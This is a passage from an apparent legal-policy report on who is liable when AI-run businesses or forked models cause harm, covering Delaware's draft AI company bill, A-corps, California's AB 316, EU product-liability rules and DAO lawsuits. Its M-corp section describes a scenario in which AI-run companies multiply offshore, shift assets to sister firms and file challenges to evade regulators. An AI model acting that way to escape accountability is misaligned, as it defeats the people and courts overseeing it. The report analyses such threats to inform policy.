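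The member's bankruptcy would close even a profitable AIC. The member would still owe the contribution, but the claim for it would compete with those of the member's other creditors. If creditors received ten cents on the dollar, a $40,000 contribution would bring in $4,000. With the AIC's own $25,000, the bookkeeping customer would recover up to $29,000.

In the sandbox, a human owner's death would not directly trigger any of this, because every member would be a company. If an LLC's owner died, the LLC would remain the AIC's member until the LLC dissolved under the ordinary LLC rules. Bayern's argument about companies without members would then apply to that LLC.

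### The bill's progress and Comer's inquiry

A Delaware committee on business uses of AI proposed the bill in June 2026. On 19 November Quinn reported that it was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the state legislature. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee responsible, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it before 2027. The bill needs a three-fifths majority in each house because it imposes a tax.

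James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives. A press release carried by Targeted News Service listed his concerns as "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

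Comer may not have long to pursue this, because Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). A Democratic chair could continue the inquiry or drop it.

### Whether Delaware's plan would help claimants

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, argue for the AIC in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They say AI agents will do business whether or not the law allows it, so banning them would fail. In their view, giving an agent a company makes its conduct traceable and gives injured people a defined entity to bring claims against. They expect that if American states don't offer a supervised way to do this, the activity will move abroad or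 onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

The first part of the argument is persuasive for businesses that join, because the bookkeeping customer would know whom to sue and could ask for a complete log. But joining is voluntary, and an operator who wants to avoid claims has little reason to accept public filings and a duty to add capital when they could form an ordinary LLC instead. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no example of a business that has moved abroad for lack of an AIC, and the ease of forming an LLC makes such a move less likely.

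The liability shield is supposed to be the incentive to join. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield has the same purpose as in any LLC. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that it seemed excessively generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. Whether Baker is right depends largely on the duty to contribute capital. His criticism is fair if the member can escape that duty by dissolving the company. But if creditors can enforce it in full, the member has less protection than the owner of an LLC, and few businesses may want to join.

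Both advocates have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would raise state revenue. But the sums look modest at first. Even 10,000 AICs paying $1,000 a year would bring in $10 million, about 0.5% of the $2 billion that Delaware already collects from companies.

### Argentina's proposal

President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a new category of non-human corporation in June 2026, according to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026). If such a company opened a US bank account or registered in a US state, the identification rules for banks and foreign companies would still require it to name a human, and it isn't obvious who that would be. An Argentine company that took payment in cryptocurrency and never registered in the US might avoid both sets of rules.

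### What state bans on AI personhood cover

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah take the opposite approach to Delaware's draft and ban legal personhood for AI. Markovic counts at least four states with such bans, which should prevent a program from owning property, signing a contract or joining a lawsuit in its own name.

They don't prevent a company from doing those things on a program's instructions. The blog post *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* calls this "legal personhood by proxy". Some states require a corporation's board members to be human, and Arbel and colleagues cite Delaware's rule. But that rule applies to corporations, and LLCs don't need a board.

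Ohio's pending bill would ban AI managers, which would close more of the gap but could conflict with Delaware's draft. If an AIC did business in Ohio, a court there would have to choose between the ban and the internal affairs doctrine, under which Delaware law would apply.

None of these laws helps a claimant find an operator. They rule out suing the software itself, so the bookkeeping customer still needs a human or a company to sue.

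### A-corps

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a type of company that would make every AI action traceable to a human. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. AI agents would run it, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it.

An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it was done with a secure digital certificate. The A-corp's owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as spending up to a fixed amount. Any contract or payment made with the certificate would be traceable to the owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

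Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make the agents behave better. Whatever an agent's goals, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. If the A-corp holds those resources and has to pay for the harm it causes, its AI manager has a reason to take precautions, even if obeying the law is not one of the manager's goals. The manager also has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers delegate badly would waste their resources and fail, so the survivors should be those that act consistently and respond to penalties.

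The certificate would work well for the bookkeeping service because the customer's contract would include it, leaving no doubt about who the owner was. It would work less well for harm that requires no contract, such as breaking into a computer network. An agent could do that without using the certificate, and the A-corp could then deny that the act was its own. If the unclaimed agent in Arbel and colleagues' household story had no certificate, A-corps would not have solved the case.

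Proponents argue that voluntary adoption of A-corps won't be enough and that the law should require them. A requirement would be easiest to enforce on businesses that sell computing power or handle money. An operator running a fork at home could cause harm without a cloud company or a certificate.

A separate weakness of the incentive argument is that a fine affects an agent's plans only if it takes away resources the agent would otherwise have used. An A-corp that holds very little has little to lose, and an agent with copies in several A-corps may not be deterred by the risk of losing one. The argument is therefore strongest for A-corps with a lot of property and few sister companies. Competition might also favour companies that profit by harming people who never manage to sue them.

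### M-corps

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, are much more worried about companies run by software. They call these companies machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic summarises their December 2026 paper.

The proposals start from the fact that nobody can imprison software. A human manager who considers breaking the law has to weigh the possible profit against both a fine and a prison sentence, while an M-corp risks only a fine or dissolution. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that AI has no body or feelings through which punishment could make it obey.

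Software can also multiply. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the US or EU. When regulators pursue one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves reachable assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

Suppose a company's illegal scheme earns $1 million and carries a one-in-five chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, leaving an average gain of $400,000. Doubling the fine would raise the expected cost to $1.2 million and remove the incentive, provided the company could pay. But if the company has moved all but $500,000 of its assets to its sister companies, the expected cost is only $100,000, however large the fine.

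Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would also register agents under human supervisors, ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. International anti-money-laundering standards could cut M-corps off from banks. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge they haven't worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

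*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that might have rights like a human's, points out that a state can dissolve the corporations it creates. This is a good answer to the worry that an M-corp would have rights nobody could take away. It is a weaker answer to the scenario with thousands of companies, because dissolving one doesn't delete its software or stop another from taking over the business. An American state also can't dissolve a Marshall Islands company, though it can forbid the company to do business in that state.

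Others may object that the threat of prison matters less than Hoel and Aguirre suggest. Nobody would normally go to prison for an honest bookkeeping error, whether a human or an AI made it, so for losses like the bookkeeping customer's, the money in the company matters more. Courts can also reverse some transfers a company makes to keep its assets from creditors, though that takes longer when the money has passed through many companies in several countries.

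Delaware's draft would address part of the M-corp argument. Every AIC needs the committee's approval, so an agent could not form hundreds of them in an afternoon. Hoel and Aguirre worry that prosecutors would have to search millions of pages of an agent's reasoning for evidence of intent, and the draft's presumptions would reduce that work. But the presumptions apply only to AICs, and an agent can already help its user form ordinary LLCs quickly.

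Salib and Goldstein, two of the A-corp's designers, have argued elsewhere that giving AI some legal rights could make humans safer. They disagree with Hoel and Aguirre about whether taking an AI's property can control it. Both pairs think each company should have an identifiable human connected to it, but A-corps need a human owner, while Hoel and Aguirre want a human in control. A person in control should be able to stop the business, whereas an owner may know nothing about it.

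### Paid figureheads

Either rule could fail if an operator pays someone to be the human named on the form. Hoel and Aguirre concede they have no solution. Delaware's draft has the same problem, because a member representative must be human but doesn't have to understand the business.

A figurehead is still more useful to an investigator than nobody. The customer's lawyer can question them under oath about who pays them, and a court can order them to use whatever control they have. Requiring real control, as Hoel and Aguirre propose, would also let a regulator act against a figurehead before anybody was hurt. But it would be hard to prove that the person lacks real control. Someone who takes only seconds to approve each of an agent's suggestions has formal control, and the logs might look much like those of a busy manager.

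Legislators could also make figureheads expensive to hire by holding them personally liable. Suppose the bookkeeping service makes a $40,000 error once every 160 months on average. A figurehead who had to cover those losses would need $250 a month to break even, which is the service's entire surplus. Somebody with savings would refuse to do it for less, but somebody without savings might accept $50 a month, because a court couldn't collect $40,000 from them. The operator would therefore tend to hire people who couldn't pay a claim.

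A rule that requires a named person therefore works better alongside one that requires money. This could be Delaware's minimum capital, if the Secretary of State sets it high enough for the business, or compulsory insurance. With insurance, customers could claim on the policy if a figurehead couldn't pay them, and the insurer would have its own reasons to find out who was really running the service before covering it.

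## Deciding who is liable for harm

Each person the customer's lawyer identifies can say the error was someone else's fault. The base developer can say they only published a model, the modifier that they only retrained it, the operator that they never touched the accounts, the owner that they only put in money, and the host that they only rented out a server. A court will make one of them pay only if the customer has a legal ground for a claim against that particular person.

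In the US, the legal ground for a claim will usually be contract or negligence. A claimant who alleges negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains.

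### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a claim by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule, enacted by AB 316 as California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers the base developer, the modifier and the operator.

The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, but it described Air Canada's attempt. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

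The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the law now expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A base developer can still try to show that the modifier's training introduced an error, and an operator can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The law firm Baker Botts therefore describes the ban as narrow.

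The law only takes an argument away from a defendant who is already in court, so it doesn't help a claimant who can't find a defendant. This limits what Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls "a simple but powerful guardrail". The claimant must also still prove carelessness. A mistake by the bookkeeping software would not be enough to prove this, but evidence that the operator had ignored earlier complaints about the same mistake might be.

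### When the only loss is money

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their finances. Lawyers call a loss of money without injury or property damage "pure economic loss", and in California a claimant generally can't recover it for negligence. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied the surrounding neighbourhood. The court saw no sensible way to decide which businesses could claim.

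Some close relationships are exceptions, such as that between an accountant and a client, who can sue over careless work. But in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the same court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to the client, not to investors who read the audit. Outsiders have a narrower claim if the auditor made a false statement meant to influence them and had no good reason to believe it. A company that published a model for anyone to download normally has an even more distant relationship with the bookkeeping customer than an auditor has with an investor.

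California also makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, even without proof that the sellers were careless. How far that rule covers software is unsettled, and it has not covered purely financial losses since *Seely v. White Motor* (1965).

### The negligence case against releasing weights

Someone injured by a fork could claim that the base developer was careless to release the model. They would have to show that a careful developer would have tested it more, added safeguards or kept the weights private, and that doing so would have prevented the injury.

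The argument for liability is that nobody can recall an open model, so its developer should take more care before releasing it. Developers also know what people do with released weights. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of models with deliberately disabled safeguards, so it is hard for a developer to claim that another one was unforeseeable.

US judges sometimes assess care by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would prevent. If L is the size of the harm and the precaution lowers its probability by ΔP, leaving the precaution out is careless when

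B < ΔP × L.

Suppose another month of testing would cost $500,000 and would cut the chance of a $100 million disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing would prevent an expected $1 million of harm, so it would be careless to skip it. Never releasing the model would avoid the risk altogether, but would deprive its users of $50 million in benefits. The expected harm is only $2 million, so releasing the model would not be careless. A claimant therefore has a better chance of proving that a developer tested a model too little than that it should not have released the model at all.

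### The defence that somebody else intervened

The most natural defense for a base model's developer is that other people made independent decisions between the release and the harm. Someone else retrained the model, and a third person may have deployed it. If a later act was unusual enough, a court may treat it as a "superseding cause" and relieve the developer of liability.

California courts have accepted this kind of argument in some cases and not in others. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because such a contest could be expected to encourage reckless driving.

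In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple should have made the app lock itself while its user was driving. A California appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty of care and that the link between the app's design and the crash was too remote to make Apple liable.

A third case, *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), concerns harm from someone else's copy of a product. A pregnant woman took a generic version of a drug Novartis had once sold under a brand name. The state Supreme Court allowed her children to claim that Novartis's inadequate warning label had harmed them, even though another company made the pills and Novartis had sold its rights to the drug years earlier. Someone harmed by a fork might cite this ruling against the original developer, but federal law required the generic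 manufacturer to copy the label, whereas nobody has to copy a model's faults, and anyone who modifies a model can test and change it. Most other states also reject this type of claim.

These cases are only analogies, but they suggest that the defence depends on how closely the harm matches the risk that made the release careless. If a developer released a model that could break into computer networks, and someone removed its safeguards and used it to break into one, *Weirum* would be the closer comparison. If an operator sold unchecked bookkeeping done by a general-purpose model, *Modisette* would be closer.

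The developer can also argue that withholding the model would have made no difference, because the operator would have downloaded another open model and caused the same harm. This defence is strong when many models have the ability in question, but weak when the developer was the first to release a model with that ability.

### Licence disclaimers

The MIT and Apache licences state that the software comes without warranty and that its authors are not liable for damage. The disclaimer protects the base developer against claims from people who accept the licence, such as the modifier and perhaps the operator. An injured customer who never saw the licence has not agreed to its terms, so the disclaimer does not normally defeat their claim.

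A developer's disclaimer of liability may affect who bears the cost in the end, because an operator who compensates a customer will struggle to recover the money from that developer. Meta's Llama 4 licence also requires users to cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads others to sue the company. That promise is worth little if Meta can't find the user or the user has no money.

A clear warning can also support the developer's case that it took care. If the developer states in the model card that nobody has tested the model on financial records, the developer is harder to blame when an operator uses the model for bookkeeping without testing it first.

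### The modifier

The modifier is easier to blame if the fine-tuning caused the error. An expert could test this by running the same invoices through the original model and the fork. If both make the mistake, the modifier didn't introduce it. If only the fork does, the claimant has evidence of causation and can ask how the modifier tested the fork.

AB 316 would stop the modifier from blaming the model, but a modifier who gave away a file and never dealt with the customer can still argue that the operator, as the business selling the service, should have checked its work. If the loss is purely financial, the modifier can also rely on the general rule against recovering such losses. A false statement in the model card, such as an invented accuracy score, could support a separate claim, but only if it was meant to influence customers like the claimant and the claimant relied on it.

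The false MIT label is unlikely to support the customer's claim, because the software would have made the same bookkeeping error under the correct label. Relabelling the software may still have breached the original licence.

### The operator

An operator has usually promised the customer something, so the customer may be able to sue for breach of contract. The rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence doesn't bar that claim, because protecting the customer's money is often the purpose of the contract.

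It is less clear when an operator is liable for an AI's mistake outside a contract. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Winston Ma argues that OpenClaw fits the traditional idea of agency because the user delegates a goal, the software chooses the method, and the consequences bind the user. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, is more doubtful. He describes a founder who has AI agents work unsupervised on market research, a prototype and investor forecasts, and lists the difficulty of holding the founder vicariously liable among the unsettled questions.

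Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful. But if the law treats an AI as a tool, there is no careless employee, and the claimant has to prove that the operator was careless. AB 316 stops operators from using the AI's independence as an excuse, but it does not treat every mistake the AI makes as carelessness by the operator. The claimant would do better to look for careless choices by the operator, such as giving the AI access to a bank account without a spending limit.

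The operator's best defence to a contract claim may be a liability cap in its terms of service. Many online services limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. California courts often enforce such limits for ordinary breaches of contract between businesses, but they do not enforce them against claims for wilful injury, as the state Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025).

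### Owners and backers

If the operator does business through an LLC, the contract is normally with the LLC, and the owners are not personally liable for the debt. To hold an owner who did nothing wrong liable, the claimant must persuade a court to "pierce the veil", which means treating the owner and the company as one.

Under California law, this requires two things. The owner and the company must not really have been separate, and treating them as separate must lead to an unfair result. The bank statements are often the best evidence of the first. An owner who paid personal rent from the company's account is in trouble, while one who kept careful books is much safer. It helps the claimant if the company had far too little money for its business, but courts rarely pierce the veil for that reason alone. If the LLC comes from another state, that state's law may apply instead, and it may be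 stricter. (Delaware's draft bill would block this kind of claim against the owner of an adequately funded AIC.)

A backer who only lent or invested money is hard to hold liable. The claimant would usually have to show that the backer controlled the business, took part in the wrong, or knowingly gave substantial help to someone who did. Paying a fork's hosting bill doesn't by itself make the payer liable for what the fork does.

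### Groups that never formed a company

If a group runs a business without registering it, its members may lack the protection from personal liability they assumed they had. When two or more people co-own and run a business for profit, California treats them as a partnership, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner can be personally liable for all the partnership's debts. Claimants and regulators have used this rule and related ones against DAOs, which are blockchain groups run by token votes.

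In *Beyond a Reasonable DAOubt*, Miller and Green describe a lawsuit against the bZx DAO, which ran a cryptocurrency lending and trading system. A hacker tricked one of its developers into revealing software keys and stole $55 million. In May 2022, users who had lost money sued, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership. In March 2023, the federal court in San Diego allowed this claim to proceed against people and investment firms that allegedly held voting tokens.

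Ooki DAO later took control of the bZx system. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform and delivered the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. In December 2022, a federal court held that Ooki was an unincorporated association that the regulator could sue. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website to shut down. The judgment was against the DAO and did not order individual token holders to pay.

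Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and several of its investors. In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco decided that Lido could be a general partnership. The judge let the claims proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly taken part in running Lido, but dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't show that it had done more than invest.

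The bZx and Lido rulings came before any trial, when judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true. They establish that a court can treat token holders as partners, but they do not decide whether those defendants were partners.

All three cases involved groups of people, so they are little help against a fork that has no human participants. A partnership needs at least two persons. A sole operator without a company is personally liable for the business's contracts, so the claimant doesn't need to argue that a partnership exists. If everyone has left, former partners may still be liable for earlier debts, but nobody becomes a partner simply because the software keeps running.

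The cases could help if several people still share the business. A modifier and an operator who split the revenue and make decisions together might be partners if they have not formed an LLC. Someone who only contributed code to the agent framework would not be a partner. Nor would someone who bought a fork's meme coin, unless the coin gave them a say in the business and perhaps a share of its profits.

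### Hosts and platforms

A web host can argue that it only rented out a computer and had no duty to check its customer's bookkeeping. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing the same services to terrorists as to everyone else. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, but the court relied on general principles about helping wrongdoers. A host that knew about a particular fraud and kept giving the customer special help would have a weaker defense.

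Section 230, a US federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A model-sharing site would probably argue that this covers the weights people upload. The operator of an AI service would find it harder to use Section 230, because its own AI produces the answers.

A platform that does more than host a fork may face more risk of liability. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), the plaintiff was severely burned when a laptop battery she had bought from a third-party seller on Amazon exploded. The seller did not appear in court. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the parcel. An app store that took payment for a fork and controlled its sale would play a similar role in some respects. But Bolger was physically injured, and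 her case doesn't help someone who has lost only money.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

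The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The previous rules, from 1985, still apply to older products. A fork running since 2025 could come under the new rules if someone retrains it heavily, because the European Parliament and Council treat a substantially modified product as new.

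The Directive's introductory text also addresses the excuse that AB 316 bars, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage if the product's defect also contributed. It also can't use a contract to exclude liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in an MIT licence would not defeat such a claim.

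Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. If an AI system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely.

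### Free models and the open-source exemption

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. But supplying the software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

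That test could matter for Meta, whose download form for Llama 4 asks for a legal name and date of birth. But Llama may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because it covers software that anyone is free to use, modify and redistribute, and Meta's licence has restrictions.

The Directive is harder to apply to a company that releases a model under the MIT licence, asks for nothing in return and earns money from a paid version on its own servers. A claimant could argue that the free model advertises the paid one, since the Directive can treat free supply as commercial. The developer could answer that the Directive deliberately protects releases on open repositories. Courts will have to decide how close a connection to a paid business makes a free release commercial.

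The Directive excludes mere information, including a program's source code, so the base developer could also argue that a file of weights is just information until somebody runs it. This argument would not help an operator, whose running service is clearly software.

If a business builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the business, not the base developer, is liable for the model's defects. Suppose an operator sells a fork that controls home heating systems, and a fault in the original model causes a fire. The homeowner could claim compensation from the operator even if the operator had no way to find out who made the original.

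### Modified products and makers nobody can find

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

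Turning a general-purpose model into a heating controller might meet both conditions, but it might not meet the first if the base developer's risk assessment had anticipated that use. This is slightly odd, since a developer that assesses risks more thoroughly could make people who modify its model less likely to count as manufacturers.

The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is straightforward when someone fits new brakes to a car and the airbag turns out to be faulty, but it is harder with a language model, because a fork's answers depend on the original weights and the fine-tuning together. An expert would have to show that the original model fails in the same way without the fine-tuning.

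If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from whoever imported the product, or from a representative that the manufacturer has formally appointed in the EU. If there is neither, they can claim from a company that stores, packs or ships the product. This last rule is unlikely to help someone harmed by a fork that customers use online, because nobody needs to ship it.

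A claimant who can't identify any of these businesses in the EU can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

These rules give app stores and resellers a reason to keep good records. They don't reach an anonymous operator who sells from a private website, because there is no distributor to ask. Member states may set up funds for people who can't get compensation, but they don't have to.

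The time limits are more helpful to an injured person who is still looking for the business responsible. The three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when the person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of that business. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if no one has found the maker.

### When the AI Act makes a modifier a provider

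The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, among other duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this test easier to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold based on computing power. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third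 of the computing power used to train the original model.

A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose the bookkeeping model has seven billion parameters and its developer trained it on ten trillion tokens. Its training took about 4.2 × 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is 1.4 × 10²³. If the unnamed account fine-tuned it on 20 million tokens of accounts, that took about 8.4 × 10¹⁷, roughly 170,000 times too little to reach the threshold.

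An anonymous modifier may not know how much computing power the original developer used. Freshfields explains that the threshold is then one-third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold would still be about 40,000 times the computing power used to make the bookkeeping fork.

The Commission chose a high computing-power threshold so that most people who fine-tune models would not have these duties. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because fine-tuning that uses little of it can remove a model's safeguards. Someone could therefore make a model much riskier and become its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without becoming its provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

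Even a modifier above the threshold has to document only their own changes and new training data. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but those fines do not go to injured customers.

Under another of the Act's rules, a company that puts its own name on a "high-risk" AI system, or substantially modifies one, can take on the provider's duties (Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The same can happen when someone changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. Ordinary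 bookkeeping is not high-risk, but a service that uses the same records to decide who gets a loan might be.

These rules are not yet in force. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators have postponed them to late 2027 or 2028 and that in June the Commission was still preparing guidance on what counts as a substantial modification.

### The gap left by a withdrawn EU law

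The Product Liability Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. If a fork deleted someone's family photographs, they could claim the cost of recovering them, but a plumber couldn't claim for deleted business accounts. The Directive doesn't cover financial loss that occurs without any of these kinds of damage.

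ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would have to bear any resulting losses themselves. To recover those losses, a customer would need a claim against someone other than the bank.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

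The AI Act does contain many duties, as Kokalari says, but most are owed to regulators, and they do not give the bookkeeping customer a claim for $40,000. The withdrawn directive might not have done so either. It would have made fault easier to prove, but national law would still have determined whether the customer could recover a purely financial loss.

National laws differ on whether people who lose only money through another person's fault can recover it. French law generally allows this. German negligence law mainly protects interests such as health and property, so the claimant usually needs a contract or some special ground.

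### Who owes the $40,000

The table applies when the customer is a small business and the error caused only a financial loss. In the EU version, a small private company replaces the LLC.

| Defendant | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | No claim: it had no dealings with the customer, and the loss is only financial | No claim under the Directive; perhaps a fault claim in a country like France |
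| Modifier | No claim, unless the customer relied on a false statement meant for people like them | The same as for the base developer |
| The company selling the service | Liable for breach of contract, up to any valid limit in its terms | Liable for breach of contract under national law |
| Operator personally | Liable for their own false statements to the customer, and perhaps for other wrongs of their own | Depends on national law; company managers often have some protection |
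| Owners and backers | Liable only if a court pierces the veil or they took part in a wrong | Depends on national company law |
| Web host and model-sharing site | No claim without knowing, substantial help | No claim if they only hosted the material and didn't know it was unlawful |

In both places, the customer's best claim is against the company that sold the service. The lawyer would have to show that the company promised accurate books, or at least reasonable care, and broke that promise. AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing that the AI was to blame. If the claim succeeds and the terms don't limit the company's liability, it owes $40,000 but has only $3,000 to pay it with.

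If the terms limited liability to one year's fees, a customer paying $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, which the LLC could pay in full. The contract would then be a bigger obstacle than the company's lack of money, so finding the owner would make no difference unless the lawyer could get around the limit. In the EU, the result would depend on national rules about standard terms. German courts, for example, review such terms quite strictly even in contracts between businesses.

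The lawyer should therefore read the service's advertisements as carefully as its contract. If the website promised that a qualified bookkeeper checked every entry and nobody did, the customer may have a misrepresentation claim against whoever made that promise. The operator could be personally liable for the whole $40,000 if they wrote or approved the promise. If they knew it was false, the liability limit in the terms would probably not protect them.

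Even without a false statement, the lawyer could ask a California court to pierce the veil. The $3,000 balance would support the argument, because it covers so little of a foreseeable bookkeeping loss. Evidence that the owner treated the company's money as their own would help more. If the owner kept proper records and left the profits in the company, the lawyer could probably recover only from the LLC, despite knowing who the owner was.

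## What can be done when no owner is found

The search for a person might fail because the bank verified someone who was using a stolen identity, the LLC's registered agent has resigned, and nobody answers the service's email. The customer's lawyer would still have a company, a bank account and a list of suppliers, which are enough for several legal remedies.

| Remedy | Who can seek it | What it reaches | What it leaves running |
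|---|---|---|---|
| Default judgment | Anyone with a claim against the company | The company's property | The service and all other copies of the fork |
| Freezing order | Regulators, and some claimants before judgment | Money at a bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer | The software, and most coins in self-hosted wallets |
| Lawsuit against property | Mostly governments, and trademark owners for web addresses | The property named in the lawsuit | Everything else |
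| Administrative dissolution | The state where the company was formed | The company's right to carry on business | The software, until somebody turns it off |
| Order to suppliers | Mostly regulators | A website, server or payment account | Copies on other computers |

### Suing a company that never answers

An LLC is a legal person, so the customer can sue it without knowing who owns it. If the lawyer can't find a registered agent, a California court can let the lawyer deliver the lawsuit to the Secretary of State instead. An LLC that doesn't respond within 30 days is in default, and the judge can then award damages on the customer's evidence alone.

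The LLC can ask the court to set the judgment aside, normally within six months, if it has a good excuse for not responding. This could delay payment, but it would help the search, because a human would have to come forward and explain.

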